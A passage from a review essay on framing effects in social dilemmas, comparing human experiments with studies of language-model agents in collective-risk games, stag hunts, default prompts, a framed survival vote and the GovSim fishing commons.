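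Such controls can mislead in either direction. If people report their expectations imprecisely, some of the effect of beliefs will remain after the adjustment and look like an effect of preferences. People also often assume that others are like themselves. If a name makes someone more generous, she may then predict more generosity from others, and the adjustment will make the whole effect look like an effect of beliefs. Goerg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data, since they asked about beliefs after people had chosen.

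The Zürich experiment in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measured preferences separately. Before playing, each of the 188 participants made 15 choices about dividing money between themselves and someone else. They later stated what they expected their group to contribute, and earned more for accurate answers. In the ten repeated rounds, both measures helped predict contributions. The link between preferences and contributions appeared strongest under the Community name, while people seemed to set their social preferences aside under the Wall Street name. A name might therefore affect how much people act on their existing concern for others, which neither of the two simple explanations allows for.

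The participants also said how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, so they did not have to guess what the others would do. The name had no effect on these answers. That favours the belief explanation, although with fewer than 50 people under each name, the experiment could have missed a modest change in preferences.

### Norms and misunderstanding

Whether people are giving or taking seems to affect more than what they expect others to do. Gächter and colleagues found more conditional cooperators when people had to fill a common pool than when they had to leave it alone, even after allowing for misunderstandings. These people had also stated what they would do for each level of cooperation by the others, so different expectations can't explain the gap. Beliefs are therefore a more convincing explanation for the effect of names than for the difference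 between giving and taking.

Misunderstanding could still explain part of the effect of names. A person who hasn't grasped the payoffs may treat a name as a hint about the right answer. Watching the other player move first might make the payoffs clearer, and the name would then matter less, which the belief explanation also predicts. So the Swedish experiments with sequential play can't by themselves rule out misunderstanding.

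A frame may also change which social norm people apply. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, varied the descriptions of dictator games and concluded that framing influences choices by bringing norms to mind. In an earlier study by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, people judged the same outcome more socially appropriate when the dictator reached it by giving than by taking.

Norms are hard to classify as either preferences or beliefs. A crew that thinks of the lagoon as community property may feel obliged to send only one boat, and may also expect the other crew to feel the same obligation. Feeling obliged makes the crew willing to send one boat with less confidence that the other crew will do the same, and expecting the other crew to feel obliged gives it more of that confidence. In a stag hunt, the two effects together could produce cooperation even if neither would alone.

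## Do AI agents respond to the payoffs?

Theories of equilibrium selection assume that players do what pays them best, given what they expect of one another. A friendlier name for a stag hunt can therefore change what people do if it moves their expectations past the break-even point. An agent that contributes the same amount whatever happens has no break-even point, so neither its payoffs nor its expectations help to predict what it will do. Before applying the theory to AI agents built on language models, we need to know whether their choices change when the payoffs do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of AI agents in stag hunts, cautions that selection theories are useful reference points but do not establish that such agents form and revise beliefs as the theories assume.

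### The same contribution at every risk

The collective-risk game offers a clear test because the best outcome for the group changes at a 50 per cent risk. Below that, the six players do best by giving nothing, and above it they do best by just reaching the target, which takes 20 of each player's 40 units if they share equally.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models that a company might use to run many agents at once: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. In every round, each player received the rules and a record of all contributions so far. The instructions called the pool a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target and included two hints at an equal split, but did not specify what the player should aim for.

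Most of the basic results come from self-play, in which all six players are copies of the same model. The researchers ran ten games per model at each of 11 risk levels.

**Average contribution per player in self-play, out of 40 units**

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target when there was a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100 of 100 |
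| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 77 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 of 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 of 100 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |

Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero, but human groups in Milinski's experiment reached the target far more often when the risk was high.

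A strong dislike of risk could explain why an agent gives 20 units when the risk is only 10 per cent. Suppose that a player values final cash *w* at *w*^(1−γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and a higher γ means more caution. She prefers a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40 if

20^(1−γ) ≥ 0.9 × 40^(1−γ)

which requires γ to be at least 0.85. That is cautious, but not absurd. At zero risk, however, a player who gives nothing is certain to keep all 40 units, so no amount of caution can justify giving. Nor can generosity, because the money in the pool helps nobody. Yet every model except Luna contributed about as much at zero risk as it did when there was something to lose. Luna distinguished some risk from none, but not a high risk from a low one.

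Two of the models did worse than if their groups had contributed nothing. At a 90 per cent risk, each player in such a group can expect to keep 4 units, but in 20 games at that risk Grok's players averaged 2.6 and Qwen's 2.2. Grok's groups always reached the target, usually around the seventh round, but kept contributing afterwards. Qwen's players gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then, in 95 per cent of cases, nothing in the tenth. All 110 of Qwen's groups would have reached the target if every player had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

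### Telling the agents what they are playing for

Experimenters can pay people, but they can only describe money to a language model. Unless the instructions make the model's own earnings the goal, a model that ignores the payoffs may just have interpreted the task differently, for example as doing its share.

Huynh and colleagues tested this by replacing the loaded phrases with neutral ones. In a further version, they also added the opening statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

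**Average contribution with neutral wording, with and without the stated goal**

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

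Neutral wording alone made little difference, but the stated goal nearly eliminated Haiku's and Flash-Lite's contributions when there was no risk. Both still gave about 20 units at a 10 per cent risk. Only Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk, roughly as the theory predicts for selfish players who coordinate. But at a 10 per cent risk, Luna's players still gave 7.7 units each, and this money was wasted because none of the ten groups reached the target.

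The goal sentence does more than the frames discussed so far, because it tells the agent which payoffs count. The researchers tested only one version and didn't try telling agents to care about the group's earnings, so we can't tell whether the models responded to having a clear goal or to that goal being selfish.

Removing the hints about an equal split did not significantly lower any model's average contribution, but it raised Qwen's from 18.4 to 34.8 units. Although Qwen's groups then reached the target in all 30 games instead of none, their players' expected earnings fell from 10.8 units to 5.2.

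### Correct answers and unchanged choices

To check whether the models could work out which choice paid more, Huynh and colleagues questioned one player in each of 150 games, in separate calls that did not affect play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked a harder question, whether a player would get more cash on average by giving 2 units in every round and reaching the target or by giving nothing and missing it.

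Haiku always answered correctly, Flash-Lite did so 99 per cent of the time and Luna 84 per cent. All three changed their answers with the risk. But the players who gave these answers contributed 20.1 units on average at a 10 per cent risk and 20.3 at 90 per cent. Qwen always answered that giving nothing paid more, whatever the risk, but still gave about 18 units.

The question is easier than the decision because it specifies what the group will do. In Flash-Lite's games, though, the group's behaviour was easy to predict, since the other five players nearly always gave exactly 2 units a round. At a 10 per cent risk, a Flash-Lite player who had given 10 units by halfway through the game could have stopped and expected to keep 27, compared with 20 if it carried on. A very cautious player might still have carried on, so the contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence that these agents were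 following a habit.

An agent's behavior in one test may also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of preferences such as concern for others and for the environment. They then had the models play a public-good game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

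They instead inferred from the play both what an agent values and how it chooses, allowing for habits such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the previous move. A description fitted to one game still helped predict play in the other two. So watching an agent play a related game seems to be a better way to forecast what it will do in a commons than asking it about its values.

### Partners who never change

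Agents that ignore the risk might still respond to one another. Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted partners, whose fixed rule the model had to infer from their moves. The model should keep its money if the partners never give anything, because the group can't reach the target, or if they always give 4 units, because the group will reach it without help. If the partners always give 2, the model should give nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and 20 units in total when it is above.

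**Average contribution beside five scripted partners, over all risk levels**

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna gave less to partners who gave nothing, as human conditional cooperators would. They also gave less to very generous partners, which is closer to free-riding. Qwen gave most when its partners gave nothing and its money was certain to be wasted.

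For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with partner type. The risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always chose the best response. The models played optimally in only 186 of the full set of 1,000 games, which included a fourth kind of partner that copied the group. In all 186, the best total was 20 units, which most models usually gave anyway.

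Some early contributions may have been sensible attempts to find out what the partners would do, but that can't explain contributions made after the outcome was settled. Luna stopped contributing completely at that point, and Haiku and Flash-Lite almost did, but Qwen wasted another 8 to 12 units per game and Grok another 11 to 16. Arithmetic errors may explain part of this waste, because the instructions never displayed the running total.

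### One missed payment

In self-play, Flash-Lite reached the target in every game and, when the risk was above 50 per cent, wasted almost nothing. A simple program that gives 2 units every round would have had the same record. Success in self-play shows that copies of a model can carry out a joint plan, but not that the model would abandon the plan when it stops being worthwhile or cope with a partner who follows a different one.

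Huynh and colleagues tested the second possibility by mixing two models in the same group. When one Qwen player replaced one of six Flash-Lite players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The pool usually held 108 units before the last round, so each player had to give 2 more to reach the target. Qwen then gave nothing 92 per cent of the time, while Flash-Lite gave nothing 0.1 per cent of the time. Of all the mixed groups that included Qwen, 323 missed the target. If Qwen's players had given 2 units in the last round instead of nothing, and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of those groups would have reached it.

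This failure happened because one model's habit upset an exact plan that left no room for error, whereas coordination in human stag hunts can fail because fear of defection makes defecting sensible. Haiku's groups tended to give slightly more than needed, and they still succeeded in all 30 games with one Qwen player among them. The extra amount protected the group, even though selfish players would never contribute it in equilibrium.

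Generous partners could help a group reach its target, but other players sometimes free-rode on them. One Grok player was enough to bring five Qwen players to the target in 25 of 30 games. Luna gave 10.5 units beside five Grok players, but 19.1 beside five players of another model.

### Which model would spread?

Even if individual agents don't respond to payoffs, the people who deploy them might replace models that earn little with models that earn more. A population could then move towards an equilibrium without any agent reasoning its way there. Huynh and colleagues simulated this process using the earnings from their games. In the simulation, agents tend to copy others who earn more, and a new model occasionally enters the population.

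The result depends on population size. When the population is a single group of six, all players share the same pool and the same risk, so whoever gives least earns most and selection favours Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk, the simulated population reaches the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, selection favours Flash-Lite at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. The earnings at 90 per cent show why:

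1. When one Qwen agent joins five Flash-Lite agents, the group often misses the target. Qwen can expect 9.5 units and each Flash-Lite agent 9.2.
2. If these six are the whole population, Qwen is ahead and the others start to copy it.
3. If there are 29 Flash-Lite agents, each has only a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with Qwen. In any other group it earns 20, so its average is about 18.1.
4. Qwen still earns 9.5. It now looks like a poor model to copy, and it tends to disappear.

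The same calculation already favours Flash-Lite in a population of seven, where it averages about 11 units. So Qwen's advantage over its own group matters less when agents can compare themselves with members of groups that Qwen hasn't harmed.

However, selection can only favour habits that at least one of the models already has. At a 10 per cent risk, it favours Qwen in both populations, although Qwen's players earn about 19.5 units each and could expect 36 by giving nothing. None of the five models habitually kept its money when the risk was low. The favoured model can also change if one of the models is removed or if agents respond only weakly to differences in earnings.

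### Larger models and the stag hunt

These findings come from five models playing one game, usually ten times per condition. None of the five is among the most capable models of late 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

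Two of the games were stag hunts. In the standard version, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Cooperating is the better choice only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. In the riskier version, the corresponding payoffs are 5, 3, 4 and 0, and the threshold rises to three-quarters. Defecting is therefore risk dominant in both games, as it was in many of the human experiments.

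The published results do not show which equilibrium the models reached. Affonso reports how often the two players' choices matched, averaged over six coordination games, and this ranged from 62 to 85 per cent across the models. Two players match every time if both always cooperate or if both always defect. The models were found to be similar at coordination, but some could still preserve a shared resource while others destroy it.

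In ten other games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public-good games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. Because cooperation can change this much between generations, a result for one version is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

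Part of the spread comes from the opponents. The nine larger models faced only scripted strategies, once per condition, whereas the others also played one another. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the previous rounds and Haiku 4.5's in 50 per cent. Haiku usually cooperated after cooperation and rarely after defection. If it had met as much cooperation as Opus did, and responded in the same way, its own rate would have been about 14 points higher, which is nearly half the gap between them. (Some of the cooperation that Opus met was probably its own doing, since several of the scripts reward cooperators.)

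The last round is a better test of whether these models respond to payoffs. The players knew there would be ten rounds, so they could defect in the tenth without being punished.

**How often models cooperated in ten-round games**

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
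| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models almost entirely stopped cooperating in the final round, when cooperation could no longer earn them anything. Waiting until then to defect earns the most against an opponent who copies their previous move. With Affonso's standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, while cooperating throughout or defecting from the ninth round earns 30. Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply the reasoning that leads to defection.

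*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Teo (2026), concludes that language models neither revise their beliefs during a game nor reason back from its last round. The results above limit how far that conclusion generalises, because some models clearly treat the last round differently. However, the strong reciprocity in Affonso's data isn't evidence that models form beliefs about what their partner will do next, since an agent can copy its partner's previous move without predicting the next one.

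### Does more reasoning help?

Huynh and colleagues point to evidence that reasoning at length before answering can make models less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public-good games. Free-riding is the only equilibrium for selfish players in the standard version of such a game, so these models may have been better than others at pursuing their own payoff.

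The effect is not universal. Affonso compared three pairs of models, with and without extended reasoning, on the same ten cooperation games. Cooperation was almost the same with and without reasoning for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3 and 39.8 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5 and 28.5 per cent). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated somewhat more than its V3 model (36.6 per cent compared with 31.0).

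An agent that free-rides in a public-good game would not necessarily defect in a stag hunt, where a selfish agent that reasons well should cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner will. To predict its choice, we would need to know what it expects its partner to do and what in the instructions might change that expectation.

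## Does wording change what AI agents choose?

Changing a few words in a prompt can reverse an AI agent's choice in a commons game or a vote, even when the payoffs stay the same. These effects are often larger than the effects of renaming a game for human players, and they differ greatly between models. It is less clear whether wording affects agents in the same way it affects people, because the main experiments recorded what the agents chose but not what they expected others to do.

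### A number already filled in

In October 2026, Montero-Porras and colleagues reported a study of how AI models choose when the prompt already contains an answer. They gave seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba one decision in each of two four-player games.

In the commons game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens. A player who takes *x* when the group takes *X* earns

*x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*)

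Selfish players have one equilibrium, at about 18.4 tokens each, while the group earns the most at 11.5 tokens each. In the threshold game, each player starts with 50 units and gives between 0 and 30. If the group gives at least 60 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone keeps only a tenth of it.

After the rules, most prompts added a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences about that number.

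A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates how probable each candidate is. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the effect, because they let them work out how likely a model was to give any particular answer without asking it hundreds of times. For example, if a model writes 26 as two tokens, the probability of 26 is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability that "6" comes next.

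The pull of a default is the probability that a model chooses the default answer when the prompt includes it, minus the probability that it chooses the same answer when the prompt has no default. For example, if a model takes 26 tokens 5 per cent of the time with no default and 65 per cent of the time when 26 is filled in, the pull is 60 percentage points.

**Average pull of a default, in percentage points**

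| What the prompt says about the number | Commons game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| It is shown by default, and you should select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests it, and you should choose your preferred number | 70 | 32 |

All four sentences leave the agent free to choose another number. In both games, the default influenced the agent's choice least when the sentence told it to select whatever it preferred. In the commons game, this wording weakened the effect of both restrained and greedy defaults, so a designer who used it to guard against a harmful default would also lose much of the benefit of a helpful one.

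The averages hide large differences between models and wordings. When the default was 18, Llama 3.3 took 18 tokens with a probability of at least 99 per cent under three of the wordings, but practically never when told to select whatever it preferred. When the default was 26, GPT-5.1 took 26 tokens at least 92 per cent of the time under every wording. The effect also depended on the game, so a model that is little affected by a default in one test may follow it in another. When the prompt called the number pre-selected, the average pull on GPT-5.4 was 63 points in the commons game and 4 in the threshold game, while the pull on Llama was 35 points in the commons game and 97 in the threshold game.

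Defaults had more effect when they differed from the answer the model already gave most often. This is partly because a default can add at most 20 percentage points to an answer the model already gives 80 per cent of the time. Defaults also had less effect when the only permitted answers were 0, 15 and 30.

People also follow defaults in this commons game. In an earlier experiment, people who saw no default took 14.4 tokens on average in the first round. A restrained default of 11 moved the average 44 per cent of the way towards 11, and a greedy default of 23 moved it 63 per cent of the way towards 23. The models moved further than people towards the restrained default, going slightly past it on average, and about as far as people towards the greedy one, at 59 per cent. The effect on people faded in later rounds. The models made only one decision, and the GPT models did so without reasoning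 first, so the results may not hold for agents that play repeatedly or reason before they act.

### Could the default be a focal point?

Only the threshold game tests equilibrium selection, because the commons game has a single symmetric equilibrium. In the threshold game, all four players giving nothing is an equilibrium, since one player can give at most 30 of the 60 units needed. All four giving 15 is another. Each player then keeps 35, but a player who gave less would make the group miss the target and would keep no more than 5. Unequal divisions of the 60 units are equilibria too, such as two players giving 30 each and two giving nothing.

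A default could help the players settle on one of these. Suppose a player thinks the other three will either all give 15 or all give nothing. Giving 15 leaves her with 35 in the first case and 3.50 in the second, while giving nothing leaves her with 5 in both. She should therefore give 15 if she is at least 5 per cent sure that the others will. A pre-filled 15 could easily make her that sure, if she thought everyone had seen it.

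If defaults work through expectations in this way, agents should follow some and not others. In the commons, an agent that wants to earn as much as possible and expects the other three to follow the default, *d*, should take 46 − 1.5*d* tokens, up to the limit of 30. That means taking 29 or 30 if the default is 11, 19 if it is 18, and 7 if it is 26. In the threshold game, the same agent should follow a default of 0 or 15 but give nothing if the default is 30, because the others will give 90 between them, which is enough to meet the threshold.

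The models did not behave like this. Several were very likely to take 26 tokens when that was the default, although four players who all did so would lose 7.80 each. In the threshold game, when the prompt called the number pre-selected, Llama's answers shifted almost entirely to the default whether it was 0 or 30, and GPT-5.4 mini's did so whether it was 15 or 30. In the commons, the average shift toward the default was largest when the default was 18, where following it is close to the best reply, but that alone is weak support for the expectation account.

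The prompts didn't mention whether the other players had seen the same default, so this test is inconclusive. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether the models were anchoring on the number, obeying what looked like an instruction or reproducing a pattern from their training data.

### One vote described in two ways

Agents that cannot communicate can base their choice only on the prompt. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for A or B in an imaginary life-or-death ballot. Voters who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of all voters choose B.

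One prompt described the consequences for the individual. The model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half did the same. The other described the consequences for the group. If most people chose A, those who chose B would die, and if most chose B, everyone would survive. Each model answered each prompt 20 times in separate sessions. Overall, the models chose B in 4.3 per cent of answers with the individual wording and 68.8 per cent with the group wording.

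**How often each family chose B**

| Family | Models | Individual wording | Group wording | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 85 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | 84 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | 80 |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 71 |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | 66 |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | 65 |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | 42 |
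| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 10 |

These percentages count refusals and unclear answers as not choosing B. All of Claude's valid answers were A with the individual wording and B with the group wording. Only DeepSeek's shift was small enough to be due to chance. The sample is effectively smaller than 3,280 answers, because the researchers allowed very little randomness, so a model asked the same question 20 times mostly repeats itself. But all 11 families shifted in the same direction, which is hard to dismiss.

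Unlike a stag hunt, the vote gives an agent that cares only about its own survival no reason to choose B, whatever it expects of the others, because choosing A can never get it killed. Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria, and both save everybody. People die only if the vote is split and B loses. An agent might choose B to protect others who have chosen it, and the group wording draws attention to them.

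A frame that persuades only some of the agents can do harm. With the group wording, Gemini's 70 valid answers were 40 for A and 30 for B. In an election with those votes, the 30 that chose B would die. With the individual wording, no Gemini model chose B, so everyone would survive.

The two prompts also leave out different facts. The individual wording never states that everyone survives if B wins, and the group wording leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. A model that answers without reasoning first might miss these facts. The group wording raised the share choosing B from 5 to 81 per cent among answers without visible reasoning, but only from 0.3 to 25 per cent among answers with it. Reasoning may have helped the models notice that the votes were equivalent, but the two sets of answers came from different mixes of models, which could also explain the difference.

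Wang and Zhang suggest that isolation makes framing effects stronger, because agents can't correct their beliefs by talking to one another. Their experiment included no agents that could communicate, so it doesn't test this.

### Competitors, enemies and friends

*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) compared models with people in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first and the other responds. If both players cooperated, each earned 20, and if both defected, each earned 8. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator earned nothing. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played each other for ten rounds. The instructions described the other player as just another participant, someone who shared an enemy with the player, or a competitor.

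**How often players cooperated**

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The competition wording lowered cooperation by 58 points for GPT-4, 20 for the older GPT-3.5 and 17 for people. In this case, the more advanced model was more sensitive to wording. People played only once, in an earlier experiment, whereas the figures for the models are averages over ten rounds. If a defection in one round provokes another in the next, the averages will exaggerate the immediate effect of the wording.

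The effect on people is surprising, because the Community and Stock Market names had made no difference in Sweden when players moved in turn. Perhaps the word "competing" changed players' goal, since it can imply that the aim is to earn more than the other player.

Engel and colleagues also had GPT-4 move first against people in 304 pairs. The wording mattered much less in these pairs and had no significant effect on the people's choices. GPT-4 usually cooperated at first but responded strongly when people defected, as about four in ten did in the first round. An effect found between copies of a model may therefore be a poor guide to groups that mix AI agents and people.

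In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) compared the effects of context and payoffs on three models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. The models played four games in five settings, including a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends, with 300 runs of each combination. GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the payoffs, and often defected even when cooperating earned more regardless of what the other player did. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs. It mostly cooperated in the stag hunt, where cooperating was worthwhile if the other player had more than a one-in-six chance of cooperating, and mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. But when the other player was a friend, it cooperated in every game.

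The models were told to make the choice that would most benefit the friendship in the friends prompt, and the one that would earn the largest profit in the business prompt. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the models following instructions about what to value. Similarly, a sentence about final cash changed how much some models gave in the collective-risk game.

Later models still respond to context, but not always in the same way. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests of AI safety, models that saw only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time on average. Realistic stories made them more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that retelling a public-good game as a community project left Llama 3.3's contributions almost unchanged, at about 94 per cent. The same retelling reduced the share of free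 riders for OpenAI's o1-mini from 69 to 46 per cent, though the paper describes the core behaviour as much the same.

The order of the options can also affect coordination. In a game from GT-HarmBench where two players had to pick the same option, models succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Shuffling the options lowered the models' success rate by 10.5 percentage points. Some of their success had therefore come from using an option's position in the list as a focal point, which works only if both players see the options in the same order.

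### Does the frame change what an agent expects?

Among people, a friendlier name for the game can raise players' estimates of how much others will cooperate past the break-even point. To test whether this happens in AI agents, an experimenter would have to ask them for their estimates under each wording. The experiments on defaults, voting and competition report no such estimates. Engel and colleagues expected frames to affect cooperation by changing beliefs, but cooperation rates alone can't confirm that.

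Lorè and Heydari asked for reasons in a few cases. GPT-4's explanation for cooperating in a business stag hunt was that the other executive would see the mutual benefit. In a prisoner's dilemma with a friend, its explanation included both shared values and the likelihood that the friend would cooperate. These explanations suggest that expectations about the other player affect the choice, but they are isolated examples, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

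Other evidence suggests that wording can affect choices more directly. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on a prisoner's dilemma. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time, even when the researchers changed the payoffs or the surrounding description. When the actions were simply renamed "Circle" and "Square", these models chose an erratic mixture of the two. A change in expectations can't explain why an agent that wants only points would almost always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The word "Cooperate" may instead have made that action seem like the right answer, or suggested that points weren't all that mattered.

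Models can nevertheless use information about other people strategically. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on a snowdrift game, in which each player would rather leave the work to the other but would do it alone if necessary. Each player earned $2.25 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned $1.50 and the defector $3. A selfish player should therefore cooperate only if the other player's chance of cooperating is below two-thirds. The prompt included the percentage of a wider community who believed that cooperating was good.

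With no guidance about how to use this figure, the models tended to cooperate less as it rose, as if they could leave the work to others. When the prompt added that the user cared about conforming to the community and being consistent, as well as about money, the models instead tended to cooperate more as the figure rose.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing beliefs, but it varied information, not just wording. Klingborg and colleagues also asked the models what others *should* do rather than what others *would* do, and the two answers can differ widely. In their prisoner's dilemma, the models became more likely to endorse cooperation as community support rose, yet they hardly ever cooperated themselves when they had to state a belief.

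Even a model's predictions may not determine its choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimated three models' predictions about their opponents in repeated games, using both the models' internal activity and their statements. In about 95 per cent of games, the models would have earned more by playing the best response to their internal predictions than they actually did. A frame could therefore change an agent's prediction without changing its action. The study compared different opponents rather than different frames, so it does not show how often this would happen.

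An experiment with a stag hunt could separate the explanations. Researchers could present the game to a model under two names and ask it, in separate conversations, how likely the other player was to cooperate. If the friendlier name raised that estimate past the break-even point and the model's choice changed too, that would support the human explanation. In another version, the prompt would state that the other player cooperates 70 per cent of the time. If the name still changed the choice, it would have to be affecting something other than the model's expectation of the other player.

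## Do groups of AI agents preserve or exhaust a shared resource?

In several simulated commons, groups of AI agents have used up resources they could have preserved. Most experiments measure how long the resource lasted. To tell whether a failed group settled on the worse of two equilibria, we also need to know what each agent could have gained by acting differently.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, each agent can therefore take 10 tons every month and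 the stock will still recover to 100 tons.

If the fishers are selfish and don't know which month will be the last, cooperation and collapse can both be equilibria of this game. Suppose the other four take 10 tons each. The fifth can take 10 tons every month, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) if δ is the weight on the next month, or take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the fishery. Restraint is at least as good if δ is 5/6 or more. But if the other four try to take everything, the fifth can't save the fishery by holding back, so it should take what it can too.

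In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could preserve a shared resource for 12 months. They ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three versions of the task. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main results failed in every run, and several used up the resource in the first month.

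Many of these failures look more like poor arithmetic than distrust. When models chose a catch on their own, with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also kept the resource longer. Telling the agents the largest sustainable catch, and warning them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more, extended survival by four months on average. The agents might have failed to work out this limit themselves, and it could also have served as a focal point.

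Without conversation, the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with groups that could talk. But their agreements were fragile. When Piatti and colleagues added a profit-seeking newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

### Later models in the same commons

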